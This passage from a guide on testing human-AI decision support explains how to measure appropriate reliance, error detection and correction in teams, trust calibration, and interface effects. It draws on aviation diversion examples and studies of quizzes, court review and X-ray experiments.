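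So far, every wrong decision counts the same. But the captains' own mistakes might mostly send passengers to airports with poor connections, while the assistant's mistakes send aircraft to short runways. If an error that the assistant causes does ten times as much harm as one it prevents, the net benefit is 0.12 × 0.75 − 10 × 0.03 × 0.30 = 0. Specialists will often disagree about the weight, so testers can report the weight at which the benefit disappears, here ten, and let the specialists discuss whether the true figure is likely to be higher or lower.

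The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Answers on which the person and the AI agree do not change. If both are right in 84% of real decisions and crews talk themselves out of the right answer in just 1% of those, they lose another 0.84 points, almost as much as through the AI's errors.
- The first judgement is what the person would have decided without the AI. A captain who knows that advice is coming may think less carefully.
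- The errors in the trial are about as easy to notice as those in service. Obvious seeded errors would make RSR too high.
- People respond in service as they did in the trial. If rarer errors make crews less alert and RSR falls to 0.40, the gain shrinks only to 7.2 points, but the benefit now disappears at a harm weight of five.

The last result is a good reason to publish the harm weight with the gain, which barely registers the change.

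### What the ratios leave out

RAIR and RSR exclude both-wrong cases. If the captain and the assistant both choose B and the first officer's question leads them to A, the crew have done well, but neither ratio changes. Schemmer and colleagues consider such collaboration important but outside the scope of a reliance measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, sets out three competing views of what such measures should count. This outcome is appropriate reliance under one view and beneficial under-reliance under another. The third view, on which RAIR and RSR are based, has no term for it. Testers who plan both-wrong cases should report separately how many of them ended well.

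RAIR also fails to distinguish partial corrections from no correction at all. Suppose the captain wants B, the assistant correctly proposes A, and the crew give up B but choose C, which is out of range. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces formulas in which RAIR's denominator includes every case where the person starts wrong and the AI is right. This case therefore counts as a failure, just as it would if the crew had kept B. Yet the assistant persuaded them that B was unsuitable, and the developer may only need to make its reason for preferring A clearer.

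For numerical answers, testers can measure partial shifts with the weight of advice, one of the measures that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. It is the distance the person moved towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. If the captain estimates that the diversion needs 3 tonnes of fuel, the assistant says 4 and the captain settles on 3.6, the weight is 0.6. The final estimate is 0.4 tonnes too low if the assistant was right, but 0.6 tonnes too high if the captain was right at first, so this measure too needs separate results for the two kinds of case.

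In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticize more broadly how researchers evaluate AI for clinicians. Many trials ask a clinician to accept or reject a diagnosis. In a hospital, the clinician may adopt only part of a recommendation, or see the AI's output as an alert after entering an order, too late for it to be much use. Diagnosis may also be only a small part of the clinician's job. Wrong advice that "misleads" a clinician in a trial could still prompt an extra test or an early follow-up visit, which might help the patient. Clinicians may also use the AI in ways its designers didn't plan, such as showing an explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

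The criticism comes from a position paper, not a new experiment, but it identifies a real weakness in trials that end with a button marked "accept". Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep reliance measures but place the AI within the clinician's wider work, for instance by asking radiologists to write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient. Testers can then score both what the clinician concluded and what they did next. The criticism has less force where the wrong choice is plainly unacceptable, such as landing on a runway too short for the aircraft, because the crew's reasoning about the proposal doesn't make the landing any safer.

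Luck is harder to remove. A captain who rejects every proposal because he dislikes the assistant will be right whenever the assistant is wrong, so his RSR will be high even if his judgement is poor. A careful captain may follow advice that was 95% likely to be right and still be wrong. Over many cases, testers can identify the first captain by his low RAIR. In a single case, correctness doesn't show whether the decision was reasonable given what the captain knew. The ratios also count a missed connection and a closed runway equally unless testers report them separately or weight them differently.

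### Separating too much reliance from bad judgement

Guo and colleagues account for luck and severity by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the human's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. The payoff can include severity, so a short runway can lower it far more than a missed connection. Following the AI's advice over a better first answer lowers the expected payoff slightly if the advice was only a little less likely to be right, and much more if it was almost certainly wrong.

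Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. People over-rely if they follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would. They can also follow it as often as the ideal decision-maker would but in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues measure separately as discrimination loss.

In the diversion example, the captain and the assistant disagree on 15 of every 100 decisions, and the assistant is right in 12 of those 15. Suppose all errors are equally serious and the available information is always enough to tell who is right.

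| Who settles the 15 disagreements | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Crews who always follow the assistant | 12.0 |
| The actual crews | 11.1 |
| Ideal crews who follow the assistant only as often as the actual crews do | 12.9 |
| Ideal crews | 15.0 |

The actual crews follow the assistant 9.9 times (9 good corrections and 0.9 bad ones), or in 66% of disagreements. Ideal crews would follow it in 80%. If the actual crews chose the best possible 9.9 occasions, they would make 12.9 right decisions instead of 15, so they lose 2.1 by following the assistant too seldom. They lose another 1.8 by following it on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the number of right decisions an ideal crew could add to the better of the captain and the assistant, which here is 15 − 12 = 3. This gives a reliance loss of 0.7 and a discrimination loss of 0.6.

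These losses call for different remedies. Evidence that the assistant is usually right could reduce the first, while reducing the second requires helping crews recognise its bad proposals, for example by putting a clear date on the airport data. RAIR and RSR contain much of the same information, but they don't show how much of the total loss comes from each source.

The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that people did follow the AI slightly too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake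 hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' judgements. Guo and colleagues concluded that this experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together.

The method depends on the probability that the AI was right in each case, which nobody knows when every case is different. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit, which assumes the ideal decision-maker knows the answers, and a lower limit, which groups similar cases. The diversion example uses the upper limit, so it exaggerates what real crews could achieve. The method also needs a human judgement made without the AI, and its ideal decision-maker can only choose between the two existing answers.

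### A quiz tournament

People sometimes do better than that. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI agents. On the relevant questions, each team first agreed on an answer without help, then saw two AI agents' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer.

Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answer was right in 42.8% of cases and their final answer in 81.7%. Someone, human or AI, had started with the right answer in 81.2% of cases, so picking that answer every time would have scored slightly lower than the teams did. The teams did better because they sometimes worked out an answer that nobody had proposed.

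The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to accept help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their initial decision was right. These headline error rates are very low, but they are less reassuring given their denominators.

| Starting position | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Team wrong | 998 | 3.9% failed to switch |
| Team wrong, one AI repeated its mistake and the other was right | 31 | 64.5% failed to switch |
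| Team right | 666 | 1.7% switched to a wrong answer |
| Team right, neither AI agreed with it | 62 | 12.9% switched to a wrong answer |

The 3.9% is about 39 decisions, and 20 of them came from the 31 cases where one AI agreed with the team's mistake. Of the roughly 11 teams that gave up a right answer, 8 did so when neither AI supported it. In most of the 666 cases, at least one AI agreed with the team, so the team was under little pressure to change its answer. Counting only the 62 cases where both AIs contradicted a correct team gives an RSR of 0.87, whereas counting all 666 would inflate it to 0.98.

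In 820 of the 998 cases where teams started "wrong", they were unsure or had no answer, and they failed to switch in only 1.1% of those cases. In the other 178 cases, the teams were confident and wrong, and they failed to switch in 16.9%. The second figure is far more relevant to a captain who has just announced his plan, and an average over both groups would hide it. Testers should therefore ask how sure the person is when they ask for a first judgement.

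Under Gor and colleagues' formula, a team that starts wrong fails only if it keeps its first answer. Switching to another wrong answer does not count as a failure, although it would lower RAIR. The exact rates deserve some caution because the totals, 998 and 666, add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study. The question writers deliberately looked for topics on which either people or AI struggle, so a developer would have to reweight the results before applying them elsewhere.

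### Reviewing court judgments

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) took their cases from real court files and did not ask participants for a decision before showing them the AI's advice. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued because the other side never responded. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court check requests for these judgments in debt cases and have an average of about four minutes for each. The researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements and cites the passages that support its recommendation.

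Sixty-six law students, randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, each received 12 cases. The analysis covers 408 of a possible 792 case evaluations, 204 per group. On average, students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took 12.8 seconds less per requirement.

Worledge and colleagues estimated over-reliance by counting how often a student with the assistant accepted its wrong recommendation when a student without it had judged the same requirement correctly. The assistant's accuracy on the seven requirements ranged from 87% to 98%, which implies roughly 100 wrong recommendations among 1,428. Students caught most of them but accepted some.

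This design avoids the artificial first judgement, and random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair. However, it is less informative about individual decisions. If one student accepts a wrong recommendation and another, working alone, gets the answer right, the first may have trusted the assistant too much or may be the weaker lawyer. The resulting counts resemble RAIR and RSR, except that they compare two people instead of one person's decisions before and after the advice.

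The results for defective cases show why denominators and harm weights matter. The counts below follow from the rates in the paper.

| Type of defect | Defective cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Valid cases accepted, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent a judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 | 82%, 91% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 | 93%, 91% |
| Needs an amendment | 44 | 38 | 39 | 69%, 82% |

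The paper's 13% relative improvement on the most serious defects amounts to a single case. In identifying claims that asked for too much money, accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%, but students with the assistant caught six more of the 18 excessive claims and wrongly rejected four or five more valid ones. If ordering an absent debtor to pay too much does more harm than sending a valid request back for another look, the assistant brought a substantial benefit that barely shows up in the accuracy figure.

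Because the cases came from real files, their mix of defects is closer to that found in service than the mix in a trial where half of the cases contain errors. However, this meant that only 11 cases had the defects that matter most. The time limit may also have affected the comparison, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied after ten minutes, and the students without the assistant were slower.

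The students without AI may also be the wrong baseline for the court. They had a checklist and more time than court staff, who have four minutes per case, and they caught 8 of the 11 most serious defects. In a random sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with such defects, and the court had granted all six. An assistant could help the court more than it helped the students, or court staff might accept more of its mistakes because they have less time. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

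## Measuring teamwork

RAIR and RSR compare a person's decisions before and after the advice, but not what happened in between. Suppose a captain announces B, the assistant proposes A, and the crew land at A. The assistant may have persuaded the captain, the first officer may have found the closure notice, or the controller may have mentioned the runway. RAIR counts all three cases as successful reliance on the assistant. To find out who corrected the captain, testers have to measure how the crew and the assistant worked together.

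### What team research measures

Airlines began training crews in teamwork after accidents in the 1970s. In 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem, although his colleagues had mentioned the fuel. The training, called crew resource management, teaches crews to speak up, listen and share the work.

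In 2005 the psychologists Eduardo Salas, Dana Sims and Shawn Burke listed five things that effective teams do, known as the Big Five. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* applies this list to AI. In an effective team, somebody leads, and members monitor each other's work, back each other up, adapt when the situation changes, and put the team's goals before their own. This requires a shared understanding of the task, trust in each other, and closed-loop communication, in which the receiver confirms a message and the sender checks that it was received correctly.

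Monitoring and backup matter most for catching errors. A first officer monitors by noticing that the captain has selected the wrong runway, and provides backup by getting the selection changed. A team can be good at monitoring but bad at backup, as on Flight 173.

Researchers often measure these qualities after the session, when observers rate the team on each one or the members fill in questionnaires. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested teaming features at a ground station where participants followed flights. Participants preferred the station with the features and reported that it gave them enough situation awareness and reduced their workload. Such answers show what people prefer, but, as with NASA-TLX and SART, they cannot include an error that the participant never noticed.

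Counts of behaviour can be ambiguous. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2020) found no agreed set of measures for such teams. It describes intervention frequency, which is how often the operator interacts with the machine. A pilot who intervenes ten times may have corrected ten mistakes or overridden ten correct actions. Similarly, a crew and its assistant could score 4 out of 5 for monitoring if the crew caught all the assistant's mistakes and the assistant missed all of the crew's, or the reverse.

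### Scoring each error

Instead of giving the session one mark, testers can keep a record of every error:

- who introduced it, and when
- who first noticed it, and when
- who fixed it, and when
- whether the team recovered before the error could do harm

Observers cannot see thoughts, so they should count an error as noticed when somebody mentions it or acts on it. If the first officer notices a mistake and the captain repeats the warning to the assistant, they should credit the first officer with noticing it. They should record a false correction as an error introduced by the assistant. Two people should score the recordings independently, because they may disagree about when a vague remark such as "that looks tight" became a warning.

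The invented record below covers one simulated diversion. Time to notice runs from when evidence of the error became available, and time to fix runs from when somebody noticed the error.

| Error | Introduced by | Noticed by | Fixed by | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes B from day-old data | Assistant | First officer, 50 s | Captain, 40 s | Yes |
| Leaves the crosswind at A out of its summary | Assistant | Nobody | Nobody | No |
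| Enters the wrong runway at A | Captain | Assistant, 5 s | First officer, 20 s | Yes |
| Mishears a radio frequency | First officer | Captain, 15 s | First officer, 10 s | Yes |
| Overestimates the fuel left for a second approach | Captain | Assistant, 10 s | Nobody; the captain dismisses the warning | No |

The crew landed safely at A on the first attempt, so they would get a perfect score for the outcome. But they caught only one of the assistant's two errors. The assistant noticed two of the crew's three errors, and the captain caught the other. Two errors remained at landing and did no harm only because the crosswind was manageable and the crew did not need a second approach. Preventing the crosswind error requires a better summary or a crew that routinely checks the wind in another source. The assistant noticed the fuel problem but the captain dismissed it, and the developer has to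 find out why.

The time to notice a problem and the time to fix it are useful only in relation to the time available. Fifty seconds is quick when a crew has ten minutes to decide on a diversion. At Überlingen, the copilot pointed out the conflict three seconds after TCAS told the crew to climb, but the captain kept descending. Averaging the two times would hide the fact that the crew noticed the problem almost at once.

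Testers who score only the errors that somebody mentions will miss the cases in row two of the table. They can count those cases if they planted the error themselves or have an independent record of the weather.

### Errors in three X-ray experiments

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) scored corrections this way at an X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One scientist directed a group of AI agents that mapped how tiny crystals were arranged in a film. A lead agent turned the scientist's instructions into tasks for four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and displayed the results. The three experiments lasted more than 50 active hours, and the researchers kept every message the scientist and agents exchanged.

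Afterwards, an AI model searched the messages for corrections. It linked each correction to the message that introduced the error, the message that first exposed it and the message that reported the fix. A link counted only if at least two of three AI verifiers agreed. The totals below combine the three experiments.

| Error introduced by | Corrected errors | Caught by whoever made it | Caught by another agent | Caught by the scientist |
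|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | 19 | – |
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 75 | 27 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 80 | 26 |

The scientist caught 53 of the agents' 335 corrected errors (16%), while the agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 (90%). In another 36 corrections, no message showed who had introduced the error. These percentages leave out errors that nobody caught, so they are not enough to conclude that the agents were much better at checking the scientist than the scientist was at checking them. If the scientist had made ten more mistakes that nobody noticed, the agents would have caught 19 of 31, and the published record would look the same.

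The scientist's share also depends on how quickly the agents checked themselves and each other. If an agent corrects its own mistake in its next message, the scientist has no chance to catch it. A low share can therefore mean either that the scientist was inattentive or that the agents were thorough. To tell which, testers in a planned trial could switch off some of the agents' cross-checks for a random selection of errors and see whether the scientist notices those errors.

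The scientist and the agents also caught different kinds of error. The scientist's mistakes were mostly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value off by a factor of ten, and the agents found them by looking at files and calibration data. The scientist often noticed that a result made no physical sense. In one case the scientist set a minimum distance of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting without checking its effect. The scientist saw on the display that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and the agent responsible for choosing positions then repaired its program. Testers who seed only errors that can be found in files will underestimate what the person contributes.

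Noticing errors and fixing them were also separate jobs. The scientist reported only one fix in all three experiments. Of the 392 corrections, 146 needed no fix because somebody had only misread a result or stated something false. For 12 of the other 246, nobody reported in a message that the error had been fixed. Those 12 deserve attention in any safety review, since a team that discusses an error at length can easily assume that somebody has fixed it. The researchers' tables of corrections don't include times, so they don't show how long the errors went unnoticed.

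The pattern changed in the second experiment. The lead agent had a smaller memory for the conversation, so the software had to condense its contents 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other experiments. The specialists caught 59% of the lead agent's errors, up from 30% in the first experiment, while the scientist's share fell from 23% to 5%. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the smaller memory may explain this. One experiment cannot prove it, but an overall score for teamwork would not have shown the change in who caught the errors.

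AI models did most of the scoring, so the researchers checked the scores. A human reviewer confirmed every step in 18 of 21 sampled corrections, and two models from a different company confirmed 84% and 79% of all the corrections. This agreement is high enough to support the broad pattern, but not small differences between two agents. All the figures come from one scientist at one instrument, and another scientist might well catch more or fewer errors.

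### Teams with a synthetic pilot

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and colleagues deliberately disrupted teams in a series of experiments with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Each team of three had to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route, the pilot controlled speed and altitude, and the photographer set the camera. Each had information that the others needed, and they communicated by text message.

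In an experiment published in 2018, the pilot was a computer program in ten teams, an ordinary participant in another ten, and a trained experimenter who asked for and passed on information at the right moments in the last ten. Teams with the experimenter did best. Teams with the program scored about the same overall as teams with an ordinary participant, but they dealt with individual targets less efficiently.

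The messages helped explain the difference. The synthetic pilot seldom volunteered information that a colleague would soon need, and over time its way of communicating affected how the other two communicated. If the diversion assistant only answers questions, it might gradually lead two human pilots to share less with each other, so testers would have to record messages between the people as well as those to and from the AI.

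Cooke's group also developed a way to measure a team's awareness by tracking how the team responds to a disturbance. Observers record who notices the disturbance first-hand, who hears about it from a colleague, and whether the team then acts together to overcome it. They don't have to decide how much each member should know. For example, if the photographer has lost a display, the navigator may need to know about it, but not every detail of the fault.

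In a later Wizard of Oz experiment, where a person played the synthetic pilot, the researchers planned three kinds of failure: displays stopped working, the pilot behaved abnormally, and a simulated cyberattack took over the aircraft. They recorded whether the team overcame each failure in the time allowed. Teams that could change how they coordinated without becoming disorganized coped better than rigid or erratic ones.

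All the planned failures were technical. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how people recover when a machine fails, but little about whether a synthetic pilot would notice that the navigator had planned a route to the wrong target. To test whether the AI corrects the person, a trial could keep the same task, give the navigator true but misleading information about a target, and record whether the synthetic pilot questions the route.

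### Asking when the AI's picture is wrong

If testers measure shared awareness by how often a crew and its assistant agree, they can rank a mistaken crew above a correct one. Suppose the assistant relies on the old notice about B, and testers ask about ten facts. A crew that also relies on the old notice agrees with the assistant on all ten but is right about only nine. A crew with the current notice is right about all ten, but it gets a lower score because it agrees with the assistant on only nine.

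The same caution applies to programs that monitor whether team members have compatible plans. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI coach that learns from practice sessions how people with different intentions behave. During the task, it infers what each member is probably trying to do and suggests a pause if their plans don't fit together. In a randomised trial with two-person teams, the coach improved performance with few interruptions. It could help a captain and a first officer who are preparing for different airports, but it would have less reason to interrupt if both were preparing for airport B, even though the runway there was closed.

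Testers should therefore compare three things with the facts: what the crew believe, what the crew think the assistant is using, and what the assistant is actually using. In a SAGAT session, they can freeze the simulation after the assistant has proposed B and before anybody has discovered the closure. They then ask each pilot separately:

- How long is the usable runway at B?
- What runway length is the assistant using for B?
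- When did the assistant last receive airport notices?

The correct answer to the first question comes from the scenario, and the correct answers to the other two come from the assistant's log. A pilot who knows about the closure but thinks the assistant has that information too may reject B for the wrong reason, then trust the next proposal even though it uses the same old data. If the pilot knows the data are old, they can discount every proposal that uses those data until the assistant has an update.

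In a human-error case, testers also need to know whether the assistant has the captain's plan right. They can ask the captain where he intends to land and check which destination the assistant has recorded. If he has decided on B and the assistant still has A recorded, it stayed silent because its information was wrong. If it has recorded B and has the closure notice, it failed to act on information it had. Testers can't distinguish these two failures by questioning only the crew.

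Probes can change the crew's behavior. A question about the runway at B may prompt the crew to check it. The testers can hide that question among others about other airports, the weather and the fuel. They should also run some flights without a freeze, and use only those flights to measure how long the crew takes to notice the problem.

### Trust before and after an error

The usual trust questionnaires ask people how much they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable" and combine the answers into one score for how much people trust the assistant in general. For validation, testers need to know whether people trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong.

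Testers can ask the captain to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each proposed airport is to be suitable. Suppose the assistant is right in eight cases out of ten. One captain gives an average of 80 to the right proposals and 30 to the wrong ones, and another gives 70 to all ten. Both have an average rating of 70, but only the first can tell good proposals from bad. Alongside the overall average, testers can report the difference between the average ratings for right and wrong proposals, which is 50 points for the first captain and zero for the second. It is best to ask for the rating after the decision, so that the question cannot influence it, and before the crew learn the outcome.

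To see how an error changes trust, testers compare trust ratings from just before it, just after it, and several cases later. These ratings are hard to interpret without the record of who noticed which errors. If trust stays at 80 after a wrong proposal, the crew may have judged the error a rare exception, or they may have missed it. If trust falls to 40, the lower rating may accurately reflect the assistant's reliability.

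In the experiment with planned failures, McNeese, Demir, Cooke and colleagues found that trust in the synthetic pilot fell over time in high-, medium- and low-performing teams, and was lowest in the low-performing ones. Low trust may have made those teams perform worse, or their bad results may have lowered their trust. Some loss of trust was reasonable in every team because the pilot had failed. To judge how much was reasonable, the researchers would have needed to compare trust with the pilot's actual reliability at each task.

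A single trust rating for the whole assistant can also hide what the crew has learned. If the assistant proposed B because its airport data were old, a well-informed crew should trust its choice of airports less until the data are current, but has no reason to doubt its fuel calculation. Testers should ask about the two functions separately. They should also observe whether the crew checks the next proposal against another source, since people may say they trust a system less and still accept whatever it proposes.

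In human-error cases, by contrast, a captain may first trust the assistant less because it contradicted him, then trust it more once he learns that the runway really was closed. A false correction may do lasting damage to his trust even though he rejected it easily. Testers can have him rate his trust after each of these events to see whether he learns to value good objections or just comes to dislike objections.

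### Kirwan's requirements

Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL has turned much of this research into questions for designers. His *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* lists 165 requirements in eight areas, and 51 of the requirements overlap with EASA's guidance. Twelve concern shared situation awareness, 11 teamwork, and 13 errors and failure management.

The teamworking questions cover, for example, whether the whole team receives the AI's changing assessment of the situation and whether enough skilled people are available to recover if the AI fails. The questions on errors cover whether users have seen examples of wrong AI advice in simulator training, whether they can check the true state of the system on displays that the AI does not filter, and whether logs exist for analysis after a failure. User errors come under roles and responsibilities, where one question is whether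 the AI can detect poor decisions and offer alternatives.

Design teams in the HAIKU project, which developed COMBI and FOCUS, went through the questions for three prototypes, usually taking a full day for each. For FOCUS, the assistant for startled pilots, the review raised 27 issues for further work. It came early enough to change the design, and it led the designers to reconsider how the display shows whether the support is on or off and whether its prompts might interfere with other alerts in an emergency.

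The answers are weaker evidence of how the teams perform. All three prototypes received a "yes" on whether the AI can detect human errors, but the only justification for COMBI is that it could help, for instance if a crew forgot one of the factors in choosing an airport. All three also received a "yes" on whether people can detect the AI's errors. The justification is that pilots in the simulations noticed when something was incorrect, usually because of a mistake in the database, but the number of errors they missed isn't given. Stronger evidence would be, for instance, that crews noticed 14 of 20 planned errors within a minute and recovered from 12.

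Kirwan thinks teamworking may be the area that most urgently needs research, and he based these requirements largely on existing knowledge and practice. His comments on trust show why trials of prototypes are not enough. Pilots and controllers did not trust the systems too much because they knew these were prototypes, but they might trust a certified product too much. Many also said that one serious mistake in service would permanently destroy their trust. Testers can check this prediction by giving crews a serious error and seeing what they do in the following flights. Anthis and colleagues' experiment with an AI that draws diagrams gives some reason to doubt the prediction, because people lowered their bids less than the AI's failures warranted.

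### Is the AI a teammate?

William Kaliardos of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects to treating automation as a team member. In *Enough Fluff* (2022), he lists qualities that researchers commonly want in human-automation teams, such as shared awareness, shared understanding and mutual trust, and asks what it means for a machine to understand or to trust. If nobody can define these terms, engineers can't build the functions and regulators can't approve them.

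He contrasts this with how the FAA assesses aircraft. One FAA rule requires cockpit controls to be convenient and to prevent confusion, which are effects on the pilot that test pilots can evaluate. Under FAA guidance, "situation awareness" alone is not enough as a statement of a display's purpose. The manufacturer of a TCAS traffic display has to specify what pilots will use it for, such as finding another aircraft out of the window or preparing for a possible manoeuvre.

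Kaliardos is right that such terms are too vague for a requirement. A developer who reports that the assistant and the crew "trust each other" has told the regulator nothing testable about the assistant. But most of the team measures survive if testers translate them into observable events:

| Team term | What testers can measure |
|---|---|
| Mutual monitoring | The share of each side's planned errors that the other notices, and how long this takes |
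| Backup | The share of noticed errors that the team fixes in time, and who fixes them |
| Shared awareness | Whether the crew's answers and the assistant's recorded data match the facts on a fixed list |
| Mutual trust | Whether the crew rate right proposals higher than wrong ones, and when the assistant accepts, queries or rejects what the crew enter |
| Closed-loop communication | Whether each critical message gets a correct confirmation |

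Some measures of teamwork are unsuitable for an AI assistant. When pilots answer a questionnaire about whether the assistant was committed to the team, their answers show how they see the assistant, but not whether it has a function that would make it object to a bad plan.

How pilots see the assistant may still affect how they respond to it. Kirwan cites a study in which pretending that an AI partner was human did not improve performance and made people less willing to accept its solutions, while knowing that it was an AI improved overall performance. In its roadmap for AI safety, the FAA also opposes treating AI as a person. Testers can examine the effect by introducing the same assistant to some crews as a "digital colleague" and to others as a "diversion tool", then comparing how many errors each group catches.

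The crew and the system still need to be tested together, even if the system is not called a "teammate". Kaliardos himself argues that automating a task does not eliminate human errors but shifts them, often to places where they do more damage, and that new automation can change how people and machines interact in unpredictable ways. Testing each well-defined function separately would not reveal that the first officer stops reading the notices once the assistant reads them too. An event record would reveal this if the testers include an error that only the notices expose.

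## Measuring the interface

An event record can show that a crew took four minutes to notice the closed runway at B, but not why. The closure notice may have been two menus away, or in small print below a large button marked "Fly to B". To find out how the display affected the crew's response, testers have to record what was on it, what the crew looked at and what they had to do to reject its recommendation.

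### Why ease of use is not enough

Developers usually ask users whether an interface is quick, easy and pleasant. Suppose a developer replaces a three-step confirmation with a single button that loads the proposed route. Crews like the change, and it saves them time whenever the proposal is good. When the assistant wrongly proposes B, the same button lets them accept it before the first officer has opened the notices. HAIKU's tower assistant makes acceptance even easier, because its sequence takes effect if the controller does nothing.

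A satisfaction survey can favour the wrong design, as an invented comparison shows. Crews using the single button rate their satisfaction at 4.6 out of 5. Of 20 crews, 19 accept a good proposal, but 14 also accept a bad one. A second version puts the current notices beside each airport. Crews find it cluttered and rate it 4.1, but 19 of 20 still accept a good proposal and only 6 accept a bad one.

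Users' confidence is no better as a guide. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a test in which specialist users of a forecasting tool were significantly less confident in their decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty, though their ratings of the overall user experience did not differ significantly. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task. A developer who chose the version that left users most confident would have removed the uncertainty without knowing how this affected decisions.

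### Noticing and undoing the AI's errors

In an AI-error case, testers should first use a screen recording to check whether the evidence against the AI's advice was visible and, if not, how many steps it would have taken to reach. Overlooking a notice beside the advice is a different problem from missing one that the crew would have had to open three pages to find.

People may not look at evidence that is on the screen. An eye tracker shows whether the first officer looked at the notice, and software logs show whether anybody opened it. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where pilots of a simulated drone looked. Some of the pilots had a diagnostic aid that was only 60% reliable. A person can look at a notice without understanding it or giving it enough weight, as the weak effect of the annotations in Morey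 and colleagues' study suggests. Testers therefore also need a SAGAT question or a short interview.

The average time to notice an error can be misleading because it leaves out crews who never noticed. Suppose 5 of 20 crews notice the closure with one display, after 10 seconds on average, and 18 of 20 notice it with another, after 30 seconds. The first display looks three times as fast, even though 15 of the crews using it never noticed the closure. Testers should report the share of all crews who noticed within a useful limit, such as one minute.

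After noticing the error, the crew still have to override the advice. Testers can count the steps and seconds this takes and compare them with those for accepting it. If accepting B takes one tap and choosing A takes six, a busy crew with a slight doubt have a reason to accept B. A separate exercise in which the crew are told to reject a proposal is useful for measuring this, because crews who miss the error in the main trial never try to override the advice.

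Undoing takes longer than overriding, since the assistant may already have loaded the route to B, recalculated the fuel and sent a message to the airline. The clock should stop only when all of this is correct again, because a crew that restores the route to A but keeps the fuel figure for B still has an error in its plan.

### Noticing and using the AI's corrections

In a human-error case, testers need to know whether the captain noticed the correction, understood it and acted on it in time. Pressing "acknowledge" is weak evidence of any of these, because people also press it just to clear the message. Testers can ask the captain afterwards what was wrong with B. If he wrongly blames the weather, he has not understood the correction.

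Suppose the crew must turn towards A within six minutes of the captain's announcement. The assistant objects after one minute, the captain reads the message after three, and the crew turn after five. They have a minute to spare, but the message is unread for two minutes, and a more noticeable display could shorten that delay.

A correction also interrupts what the person is doing. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* points out that an alarm sound overrides a person's concentration on what they are looking at, which is useful in an emergency and harmful otherwise. Besides false alarms, the paper describes nuisance alarms, which ignore the context. An alert about B's runway would be a nuisance alarm if the crew had already rejected B. Testers should record what the crew were doing when the alert came, how long they took to resume it, and whether they skipped a step. If a correct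 warning about B makes the first officer miss a radio call, testers who measure only uptake will count the warning's benefit but not this harm.

### Compliance and reliance

A warning system affects what people do even when it gives no alarm. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is taking no precautions as long as there is no alarm. Reliance here is narrower than reliance in the sense of following the AI's advice. A captain who checks the runway because the assistant objects to B is complying, and one who skips the check because the assistant has not objected is relying on it.

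In theory, compliance should depend on the system's positive predictive value, the probability that something is wrong when there is an alarm. Reliance should depend on its negative predictive value, the probability that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. False alarms lower the positive predictive value, so they should reduce only compliance. Misses lower the negative predictive value, so they should reduce only reliance.

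People don't neatly separate compliance from reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half the trials. One group worked without an aid and another with a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

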